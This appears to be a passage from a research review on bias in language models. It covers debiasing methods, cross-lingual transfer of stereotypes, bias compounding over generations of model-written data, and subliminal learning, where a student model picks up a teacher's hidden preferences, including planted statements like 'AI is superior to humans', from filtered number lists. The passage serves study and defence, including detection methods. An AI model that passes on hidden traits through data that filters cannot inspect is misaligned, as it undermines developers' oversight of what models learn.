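$$\hat{z} = (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,z_{\text{masked}}$$

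With $\lambda = 0.5$, this is the same mean that Gupta and colleagues use, but it is computed while the model is in use, with a masked prompt instead of a gender-swapped one. The model may then choose only words that are reasonably likely under both the blended scores and the masked prompt. Across six models, the method lowered standard measures of bias by 30% to 55%, with almost no change in accuracy on reasoning tasks and less than 11% extra computation.

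The method works on a distilled student as it does on any other model, as long as the developer can see the scores for every word. But the bias stays in the weights and returns when someone runs the model without the correction. Fayyazi and colleagues also note that they can control only cues that a program can find and mask. A dialect like the one in the tweets Hofmann and colleagues used runs through the whole text, so masking it would remove most of the text.

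## Do biases and their corrections carry over from one language to another?

FairDistillation needed a separate teacher, training text and set of rules for Dutch and for French. A multilingual model, which is pretrained on many languages together, might avoid this duplication. It uses largely the same weights for every language and tends to form similar internal representations of words with the same meaning, so training in one language can change its behaviour in another. A developer might therefore be able to correct a bias once, in English, where data are plentiful. But the same sharing could carry English stereotypes into a language whose own texts lack them.

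How much carries over depends on how closely the languages line up inside the model. Suppose SentDebias finds the direction $v$ in which English representations of men and women differ, and removes it. If the same difference in Dutch lies along $u$, at an angle $\theta$ to $v$, and both have length 1, the removal leaves

$$u - \langle u, v\rangle v, \quad \text{which has length } \sin\theta$$

If the directions coincide, nothing remains. At 30 degrees half of the Dutch difference remains, and at 60 degrees 87% does.

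Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, found limited overlap between languages in how a model's internal features affect bias. They broke down the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B into simpler features and picked out those that responded differently to stereotyped and other answers. They then switched these off one at a time and measured the change in bias in English, Spanish and Dutch. Depending on the set of features, only 6% to 18% had similar effects in all three languages. The true share may be higher, because the average effect in some sets was close to zero, and chance can make such small effects look inconsistent.

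Biases can cross between languages by three routes:

- A developer fine-tunes a multilingual model in one language, for example on English product reviews, and uses it in another.
- A student learns a new language by imitating the outputs of a teacher that works mainly in English.
- A developer translates English training data. This brings in the content of the examples and also the translator's guesses, such as whether "the doctor" becomes "der Arzt" (male) or "die Ärztin" (female) in German.

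### Correcting mBERT in one language and testing it in another

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, tested five correction methods on mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT. They applied each method with text in English, French, German or Dutch, then tested the model in all four languages on translated sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs about gender, race and religion. The table shows the scores' average distance from the ideal of 50, so lower is better.

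| Tested in | Original mBERT | SentDebias, English text | SentDebias, German text | Counterfactual augmentation, English text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.1 | 7.8 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| French | 11.1 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| German | 9.3 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 10.8 |
| Dutch | 17.7 | 15.1 | 14.6 | 16.8 |

Across all 16 language combinations, SentDebias reduced bias by 13% and extra training with dropout reduced it by 10%, while counterfactual augmentation made almost no difference. The published scores imply that SentDebias reduced bias by 15% when the debiasing text and the test were in different languages, but by only 8% when they were in the same language. Reusens and colleagues attribute such results to overcorrection. The original gender score in French was 50.8, close to the ideal of 50. SentDebias moved it to 46.7 with French text but only to 50.0 with German text. In English, where mBERT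 had the least bias to begin with, every method increased average bias.

The language of the text mattered most for the two methods that continue the model's training. Counterfactual augmentation with Dutch text reduced the average distance from 50 by 15%, but with English text it increased that distance by 21%. Reusens and colleagues note that Dutch had the least pretraining data of the four languages, and suggest that the extra training improved the model's Dutch and made its associations fairer at the same time.

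These differences are uncertain because each sample had only 40 sentence pairs for each type of bias. If the model's choice changes on one pair, the score moves by 2.5 points, which is more than SentDebias's average improvement of about 1.5 points. The four languages are also closely related. However, this experiment isn't the only evidence for the general result, since Lauscher and colleagues found that their debiasing modules for BERT-type models carried over to six languages besides English.

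### What English corrections cost a chatbot

A chatbot can also lose the ability to answer in the user's language, which these tests of mBERT don't measure. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) examined seven instruction-tuned models in 20 languages. Even before any correction, three of them often failed to continue a text in its own language (outside English, Llama 3 8B stayed in the text's language only 15% of the time). The researchers therefore fine-tuned the other four, Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using only English data.

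Ordinary fine-tuning on about 95,000 examples from Qian and colleagues' rewritten passages reduced bias in other languages on all three tests in nearly all cases. But the models also answered fewer general questions correctly, wrote less varied text and switched to the wrong language more often. Direct preference optimization, a form of preference training, used 1,100 English prompts and reduced bias on every test only in the two Aya models, which their developer had deliberately trained on 23 languages. Their text became less fluent but more varied.

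Preference training on a larger set of 25,000 English prompts reduced toxic language in all four models. The toxicity score runs from 0 to 1 and rates the worst of 25 continuations. Outside English, it fell from 0.54 to 0.32 in Aya 23 and from 0.54 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1. In one case, Llama 3.1 stopped continuing a German prompt with abuse but switched to another language. Such switches can't explain the lower scores, because the researchers counted only continuations in the prompt's language.

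The corrections worked better in some languages than in others. On StereoSet, Llama 3.1's gender bias fell in all six languages tested. Its racial bias fell in English, Korean and Turkish, and somewhat in Spanish, but not in French or German, although the training data covered race. Toxicity fell more in languages with more text on the web, except in the Aya models. No property of the languages reliably predicted how well the bias corrections transferred, but that analysis covered only eight languages. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend correcting a model in the language people will use it in.

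Better alignment between languages may help corrections transfer. In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used translated TED talks to train a small network that maps Aya Expanse's representations of English, French, German and Dutch into a common space. Two correction methods, including SentDebias, transferred significantly better when applied in that space rather than to the model's own representations, as the calculation with $\sin\theta$ would predict. Experiments of this kind are still scarce, according to *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025).

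Commercial chatbots also behave differently across languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) sent 4,900 matching pairs of English and Swahili prompts to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both of which now have successors. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. For some types of bias, rates of stereotyping differed between the languages by up to 12 percentage points. The refusals suggest that GPT-5.2 has a safeguard that responds to English wording, but they can't show how OpenAI trained it.

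### Do stereotypes spread between languages?

Cao et al. (2025), in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, tested whether stereotypes from one language appear in a model's behaviour in another. They studied GPT-3.5 and two older models, mT5 and mBERT, in English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi, and found this leakage in all four languages. It included positive and neutral associations as well as negative ones. GPT-3.5 showed the most leakage, and Hindi was the most susceptible language.

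An experiment with classifiers helps to show where imported bias comes from. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, trained models to rate text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive) in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, German and English. They compared three versions for each language:

| Version | Pretraining text | Reviews for fine-tuning |
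|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | The language itself | The language itself |
| Mixed | Many languages | The language itself |
| Cross-lingual | Many languages | English |

A difference between the monolingual and mixed versions points to multilingual pretraining as the source, and a difference between the mixed and cross-lingual versions points to the English reviews. To measure bias, the researchers changed only the person in a sentence, as in "The conversation with him was irritating" and the same sentence with "her", and averaged the difference in rating:

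$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[R(s_i^{a}) - R(s_i^{b})\big]$$

Here $R$ is the rating, $s_i^a$ mentions the privileged group, and $s_i^b$ mentions the other group. A positive value means bias against the other group.

The cross-lingual versions were usually more biased than the monolingual ones, even though they had learned from about ten times as many reviews. Multilingual pretraining caused the increase more often than the English reviews did. For example, it greatly increased German bias against immigrants, although in Spanish the English reviews caused the corresponding increase.

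The results for race fit the idea of imported prejudice only loosely. Racial bias hardly changed in Japanese, where the test covered groups such as Koreans and Okinawans. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that English text contains little about these groups, whereas German text contains some of the same prejudices as text in other Western languages, such as those against Arabs. Other results look less like imported stereotypes. In Japanese, for example, gender bias went from almost none to a clear bias against men. The researchers acknowledge that some of these changes may be a side effect of multilingual training rather than stereotypes passing between languages.

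Multilingual pretraining increased gender bias in English, Chinese and Japanese but reduced it in Spanish and German, where articles and adjectives agree with a noun's gender. The researchers had predicted one of these effects from grammar. Such agreement makes a model more likely to represent gender strongly. Sharing weights between languages may then even out how strongly the model represents gender, raising it in languages that mark gender weakly and lowering it in the others.

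The evidence from newer models is more indirect. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) examined how models judge the emotionality of men and women. In Korean prompts about hiring, Claude's judgements of men and women differed by 2.04 standard deviations, several times the difference in Koreans' descriptions of themselves. Associations learned from English may have caused this, but Korean texts may also exaggerate the difference.

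*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 multilingual models in English and 29 other European languages. In every language, the strongest stereotypes portrayed women as beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men as leaders and as strong, tough and professional. This could be because the models transfer stereotypes from English or because texts in each language contain similar stereotypes. The test also covered only 16 stereotypes chosen in advance, so it could not find any that exist in just one country.

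### Do many languages dilute each other's stereotypes?

Training on several languages could also weaken stereotypes. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) found that multilingual models reproduced relatively few human stereotypes about age, gender and political groups. It proposes that conflicting stereotypes from different cultures may weaken each other, or that these models may have learned each language less well.

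*Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) reports a more controlled test of six models of about 2.7 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. When trained on the same total amount of text, the multilingual models were less biased than the monolingual ones in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

This comparison does not rule out the second explanation. With the same total amount of text, a multilingual model is trained on less text in each language, and models that have learned less will often look less biased. All of these models were weak. Four of the monolingual ones scored between 31.7% and 35.3% on a four-option reading test, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also machine-translated their bias tests from English, so lower scores can't show whether specifically French or Italian stereotypes had weakened.

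### Learning a new language from an English teacher

Distillation gives a more direct reason to expect English associations in other languages. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, trained a student to give an English sentence $e$ and its translation $f$ the same vector that an English teacher $T$ gives to $e$. For each pair, the student $S$ minimises

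$$\|T(e)-S(e)\|^2 + \|T(e)-S(f)\|^2$$

They report that properties of the teacher's English representations pass to the new languages. They had useful properties in mind, but the loss does not distinguish between useful properties and biases. SEAT uses only the angles between sentence vectors, so if the student matched its teacher perfectly, its score on a Swahili SEAT test would equal the teacher's score on the English original, regardless of how men and women are portrayed in Swahili texts.

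A teacher model's judgements can also carry over from one language to another. *FreeTransfer-X* (2022) describes a method that translates English text and gives each translation the probabilities that an English classifier assigned to the original. If the classifier rated "I am gay" as 80% likely to be toxic, a student model trained on the translations would learn to give the German version the same rating, even if it never saw a hostile use of the word in German.

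Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also tested distilled versions of their sentiment classifiers. Distillation reduced racial bias in the cross-lingual classifiers. It reduced gender bias in the monolingual classifiers but often increased it in the cross-lingual ones, significantly in German, Spanish and Chinese. The researchers measured only the finished classifiers and could not explain the difference.

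*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) trained student models on a teacher model's translations from English into Swahili, Igbo and Bambara. Students trained on several translations of each sentence had less gender bias than those trained on only one. Randomly sampling the translations reduced bias more than taking the most probable ones, which over-represent the words the teacher produces most often. But Swahili uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so a Swahili reader may not notice some of the measured bias.

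### What a translated test measures

Most of these results depend on tests that researchers translated from English, and translation can stop a test from measuring bias. One test item in *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) begins "The nurse completed the overnight shift at the hospital" and tests whether the model prefers "She was exhausted from caring for patients all night" or the same sentence with "He". In Swahili, the two continuations can become identical, leaving nothing to compare. In Spanish, a translator may write "la enfermera", a female nurse, and grammar then requires the feminine "agotada" for "exhausted". A model that prefers this version is following Spanish grammar, so its preference doesn't measure stereotyping.

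Even a perfect translation of an English-language test would cover only the stereotypes in the original. To illustrate what is missing, Kumar wrote 21 extra items on topics such as caste in Hindi, tribal affiliation in Swahili and university prestige in Korean. These items have no English counterparts, so they could not be included in the comparison between languages.

Kumar tested ten open models on 362 English items and their machine translations into seven languages. The models preferred the stereotyped version in 63% of the English items and 51% of the Swahili ones. Neplenbroek and colleagues' figures show a similar gap on CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal score is 50. Before any correction, Llama 3.1 scored 68.1 in English and averaged 59.3 in other languages.

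Lower average scores don't necessarily mean weaker preferences. If a model scores the stereotyped version at 0.8 in half of the items and 0.2 in the other half, its average is 0.5, the same as for a model with no preferences. Kumar found something similar. For a sentence about an elderly woman setting up a smartphone, Qwen 2.5 scored the stereotyped version, in which she needs constant help, at 0.93 in English, 0.72 in Spanish and 0.41 in Swahili. But across all the items, scores were about as far from neutral in the other languages as in English.

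To check whether sensitivity to wording explained this, Kumar also reworded the items without changing the language. Scores on the original and altered items had a correlation of 0.48 when the English was reworded but only 0.23 when it was translated. Scores on the Hindi translations were stable when the items were reworded in Hindi, with a correlation of 0.84. The models may hold different associations in each language, or translation may have changed what the items express, and Kumar's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

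One remedy is to keep only stereotypes common in every language tested, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did for *MBBQ* (2024). They translated BBQ from English into Dutch, Spanish and Turkish and checked the translations by hand. Models no longer looked most biased in English. Where the differences between languages were significant, models were generally most biased in Spanish and least biased in English or Turkish.

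This selection makes the languages easier to compare, but the test can't detect imported stereotypes because every stereotype in it already exists locally. A test for import would need stereotypes that are common in English and rare in the other language. *SHADES* (Mitchell et al., 2025) offers a starting point, with stereotypes from 37 regions translated into 16 languages. *StereoTales* (2026) instead has models write freely in response to culturally adapted prompts, which can reveal stereotypes that researchers did not list in advance.

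## Can a student acquire a bias that its training data do not show?

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's preference from data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. If social biases transfer in the same way, a developer can't keep them out of a student by checking its training data for stereotypes.

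Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which has four steps:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation, such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 short lists of random numbers.
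3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, and 10,000 of the rest become the training data.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, without the system prompt, trains on these numbers and then answers questions about its favourite animal.

Training on any numbers can change a model's answers a little, so a second copy trains on lists that the model wrote without the prompt. The difference between the two students' answers shows the effect of the teacher's preference.

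The replication confirmed the effect in Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and extended it to actors and politicians. The control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 78% for the student whose teacher had been told to love him. But students named three animals (elephant, dog and tiger) less often after training on numbers from teachers told to love them. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. It was also weaker with chess moves than with numbers.

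Cloud and colleagues found that the most important condition was whether the teacher and student were copies of the same model. The number lists passed on a preference between copies, but generally not between different models.

### Why the student moves towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this condition. A simplified version, close to a derivation by Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, has four steps:

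1. The teacher and student start with the same weights $\theta_0$. A little training changes the teacher's weights to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon d$, where $d$ is the direction of the change and $\varepsilon$ is its small size.
2. On any input, even a list of numbers, this shifts the teacher's output by about $\varepsilon J d$. The matrix $J$ records how sensitive the output is to each weight.
3. The student trains to close this gap. If the loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, one training step of rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J d$.
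4. The part of this change that points in the teacher's direction is

$$d^{\top}\delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step on any input never moves the student away from the teacher. At worst, what the teacher learned doesn't change its output on that input, and the student doesn't move.

An invented model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. The model's preference for owls is $a$, and its output on number lists is $0.3a + b$. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $a$ to 1, which also moves its number output from 0 to 0.3. A student that learns to output 0.3 changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output, and ends with $a \approx 0.08$ and $b \approx 0.28$. The student's preference for owls has therefore risen slightly, although it trained only on numbers.

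A different model might have the number output $-0.3a + b$. It can also learn to output 0.3, but it ends with $a \approx -0.08$, and its preference for owls falls. In a real network, the sensitivities in $J$ depend on the starting weights, so the guarantee applies only when the teacher and student start from the same weights.

The theorem covers a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it guarantees nothing about later steps, once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a full training run on a small classifier of handwritten digits with three extra outputs that had no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random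 noise.

The student then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Its training steps moved it slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, although the average alignment was tiny (a cosine of 0.0075). When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. The student's accuracy had apparently come from the combined effect of many very small changes.

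In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of classifier and attributed the transfer to the layers that the digit outputs and the extra outputs share. Training the student to match the teacher's extra outputs changes these layers, which also changes the student's digit outputs. With more extra outputs, more of the teacher's knowledge transfers to the student.

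### Telling numbers or an internal direction?

Language models are much harder to analyse, and researchers disagree about which feature of the numbers transmits the teacher's preference to the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier explanations. Zur and colleagues proposed that a model's probabilities for certain numbers are tied to its probability for a word such as "owl", so a teacher that prefers owls writes those numbers more often. Schrodi and colleagues found that the student still acquired the preference when they left the tied numbers out of training. They traced the transfer to rare positions in the lists where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers.

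Blank and colleagues add an account of what the student learns from such data. They averaged the difference that the system prompt makes to the teacher's internal state $h$ over many number prompts $x$:

$$v = \mathrm{mean}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost entirely prevented the student from acquiring the preference. Adding $v$ to the teacher's internal state, without the system prompt, produced numbers that passed the preference on. Training also shifted the student's internal state in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

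This would explain why the starting model matters. Adding $v$ makes a model talk about owls, but it also changes the numbers the model generates in arbitrary ways that differ between models. The filter removes the talk of owls but leaves the arbitrary changes, and training on these produces a preference for owls only in a copy of the same model. It would also explain why some preferences don't transfer. Among 16 animals, students failed to acquire preferences for the same animals for which adding $v$ had no effect on the original model's preferences.

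In some models, how often the teacher uses each number may be enough to pass on its preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the numbers in each list with numbers drawn at random according to how often the teacher used each one. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models. They passed on only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so order and context seem to matter more there.

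### The effect of training settings

Two papers from June 2026 suggested that the effect occurs only under certain training conditions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect when they trained small adapters but not when they trained all of a model's weights. LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and its rank sets how complex the change can be. Blank and colleagues found that the effect required an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and did not occur with plain gradient descent.

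Later experiments have contradicted both restrictions. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) used a stronger teacher, whose bias came from a vector they had trained to produce it. Students trained on this teacher's numbers acquired the bias even when all their weights were trained or plain gradient descent was used. So did Llama and Phi models that had seemed immune. The method could also transmit whole statements, such as "AI is superior to humans", although the students still gave these a fairly low probability. Tang and colleagues then found transfer in Pythia with both conditions changed at once.

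Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, offer an explanation for the earlier failures. They found that regularisation makes a student more likely to acquire its teacher's bias. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with all its weights trained named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with a rank-1 adapter. Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the effect, as did training on more lists, provided the lists were new.

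Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to fit the numbers than many separate adjustments. Adapters are a standard way to fine-tune a model with limited computing resources, so the settings that strengthen the effect are common in practice. The amount of data needed is more of an obstacle. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that existing demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples.

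### When the teacher and student are different models

Tang and colleagues tested how closely related the teacher and student have to be. They used versions of Pythia that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The table shows how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median increase in probability in those runs.

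| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. The last column leaves out the unsuccessful runs, so the typical effect between different models is smaller than its figures suggest. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

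Transfer between different models was more reliable in on-policy distillation, where the student writes text and the teacher provides its probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of models. But the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" at every position, even if the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues kept only the ten most probable words and excluded animal names, transfer fell sharply. This means that someone inspecting the probabilities could have found part of the signal, even though it was hidden from someone reading only the text.

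Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from one model to another. Feng and colleagues discuss an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answered everyday requests, and a filter removed references to the country. Students from other model families still acquired the preference, but people and language models could often find subtle traces of it in the answers. This is closer to ordinary learning from biased text than to learning from numbers.

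CTGT, a San Francisco company that sells distilled models, provides the most practical counterexample. It trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that refuses some politically sensitive questions and answers others in China's favour. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes the test, which used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Models from four American companies judged the answers.

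CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla in *Show HN*, reported that the teacher's answers to sensitive questions were seven standard deviations from what would be expected, while the student behaved like the American model it started from. Penligent's account of CTGT's 29 July 2026 release describes the transfer as not statistically significant. In one example, DeepSeek's model said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student said there was evidence.

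The result fits the theorem, since GPT-OSS and DeepSeek's model have different origins. But CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the behaviour failed to transfer. A useful comparison would be to train, on the same financial text, a student that shares DeepSeek's starting weights but does not answer selectively. If that student began to avoid questions about China, the different origin would be the likely reason that GPT-OSS did not.

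### Does this happen with social biases?

No one appears to have published a direct test of whether stereotypes about gender or race can pass through unrelated data. Nearly all the evidence concerns preferences, usually for an animal, that researchers planted to study such transfer.

The results on politicians come closest to a test of political bias. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a significantly larger effect for politicians than for animals, and suggest that a model may represent socially loaded subjects more distinctly. But they measured the change in the odds of naming someone, which can be enormous for a person the control student hardly ever names. Qwen's student also refused fewer questions about politicians than the control student, which refused 20% to 25% of them. Naming a favourite politician is a narrow kind of bias, and it doesn't show whether the student would describe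 a policy unfairly or treat voters of one party worse.

Research on images has tested preferences for features related to social groups, but not bias toward the groups themselves. Hatami and colleagues trained teacher models to prefer pictures of a certain animal, or faces with features such as beards, glasses or hats. The teachers then counted shapes in unrelated images and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. Student models trained on these numbers chose the preferred animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than control students, and some of the preferences for faces also transferred. Beards are related to gender, but the experiment didn't test whether the students treated men and women differently.

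After ordinary distillation, a deliberately planted bias can also appear more often in a student than in its teacher. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) found that a student gave biased responses 76.9% of the time and its teacher 69.4%.

There is reason to expect natural social biases to behave differently from a planted preference for owls, because the theorem concerns what the teacher has learned since the two models were identical. If a teacher's gender bias comes from pretraining, a student that starts from the same pretrained model already has it, and training on the teacher's numbers adds nothing. The risk is greater when later training, such as fine-tuning on skewed data, has changed the teacher's bias and a developer then uses the teacher's output to train a fresh copy of the original model. By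 the same reasoning, a correction to the teacher's bias could also pass to the student without appearing in the training data.

A stereotype may also be harder to transmit than a single preference. Blank and colleagues found that a preference transfers when one internal direction captures it well. Gender bias involves many occupations and traits, and removing a few directions with SentDebias left most of the occupation classifier's bias in place. Only part of such a bias might reach the student, but nobody seems to have measured this.

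### What filtering and detection can catch

A filter can remove open statements of a bias and some of the subtler traces that readers notice, but it can do little about a signal that has no meaning to a reader. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists generated by a teacher that favored pandas from those generated by the control teacher. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A difference too small to identify in one list may still add up over the 10,000 lists a student trains on.

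Checking the meaning of prose can also miss a bias. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects. Students that started from the same model acquired the preference from the wording of the paraphrases, with increases of up to 19 percentage points. This happened even when the paraphrases were faithful and the sentences contradicted the preference.

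Analysing the whole dataset with the teacher's original model works better. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt $s$ that makes the teacher's answers $y$ to the prompts $x$ most probable:

$$\min_s\ \mathrm{mean}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\big]$$

In theory, the prompt that best predicts the data is the one the teacher had. Testing every possible prompt is impractical, so the SALVE method first trains a set of vectors to stand in for the prompt. It then has the model put these vectors into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. The resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while several standard search methods never did. SALVE also identified preferences in data from which students had acquired none, so a student's failure to acquire a preference does not show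 that the data lack one.

This approach suits a bias that began as an instruction, but a bias from pretraining or fine-tuning has no original prompt to recover. Hu and colleagues did not test stereotypes. A developer would also need access to the right model, which is hard to get when another company owns the teacher.

Another option is to change the student's training. Liminal training, for example, keeps the student close to its original predictions early on and then gradually relaxes the restriction. It gave little protection in Kitkana and Arora's experiment, where the student still recognised 49% of the digits, compared with 55% without liminal training.

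The remaining safeguard is to test the student against a control student, under conditions that resemble the student's intended use. Feng and colleagues found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers. The system prompt can matter just as much. In a study by Nief and colleagues, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in 12.9% with an empty system prompt.

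## Do biases grow when models learn from earlier models' text?

Much of what models write ends up on the web, where developers collect training data, so a bias could pass through a long chain of models. Experiments on this have had mixed results. The bias kept growing in some, levelled off in others, and moved in favour of women in one. *Agentic Large Language Models* nevertheless presents it as a general fact that each round of training compounds the bias from the one before.

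### How a small exaggeration compounds

Suppose that 70% of the sentences about doctors in human text use "he", and that every model slightly exaggerates its training data. If the share of "he" in the data is $p$, the share in the model's own text is $f(p)$, with log-odds a fifth larger:

$$\log\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = 1.2\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If each model trains only on text sampled from the previous model at a temperature of about 0.83, the share of "he" would rise from 70% to 73%, 77% and 81% in the first three rounds and pass 99% in the tenth.

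Now suppose that a fraction $h$ of each round's data is the original human text. The share of "he" in the next round's data is then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.7\,h + (1-h)\,f(p_t)$$

With $h = 0.5$, the share in the training data settles near 74%. The table gives the final levels for other values of $h$.

| Human share of the data | "He" in the training data | "He" in the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 73% |
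| 76% | 71% | 75% |
| 50% | 74% | 78% |
| 25% | 82% | 86% |
| 10% | 93% | 96% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The human text limits the bias even though it is biased itself, because its skew stays at 70% in every round. The limit weakens quickly once human text falls below about a quarter of the data.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general version of this. Each round adds $m$ examples from people and $k$ from the latest model. If no model adds more than $\delta$ to the bias of its training data, the total increase over the human data is never more than

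$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With equal amounts of human and model text, the limit is $2\delta$, which the example above reaches. At the final level, each model adds 3.8 percentage points to the skew of its training data, and its text is 7.6 points more skewed than the human text.

The limit also depends on $\delta$. Taori and Hashimoto point out that $\delta$ can be close to zero if models sample answers in the proportions they have learned, and much larger if they always choose the most likely answer.

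Their experimental results were broadly consistent with this. Gender bias grew substantially in a system that labels who is doing what in a picture, where the initial $\delta$ was large. Language models became more toxic and repetitive, but much less so when they sampled their text than when they searched for the most probable continuation.

### How much web text is machine-written?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current estimate of how common AI text is on the web. The researchers ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train models on, and corrected for the detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 between early 2023 and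 early 2025.

The share of machine-written text was lowest, at 11.6%, on the few hundred sites most central to the web's network of links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages. English pages had more machine-written text than pages in other languages.

Graphite, whose work Visokay and colleagues discuss, found that the share of AI-generated articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. But it counted only new articles in English. The share across the whole web can keep rising even if the share among new articles stays level, because older pages make up less and less of the total.

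If humans wrote 76% of the training data, the recurrence would settle with "he" in 75% of the model's text, compared with 73% if humans wrote all of it. Under these invented assumptions, the web's present mix would add little to the bias. Machine-written words probably make up less than 24% of the web, since a page counts as machine-written even if a model only edited part of it.

For fine-tuning, however, developers often have models write the data on purpose. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* cites a model adapted to particular cultures whose fine-tuning data were more than half synthetic. At such shares, training on model-written text could have a much larger effect on bias.

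### Model collapse

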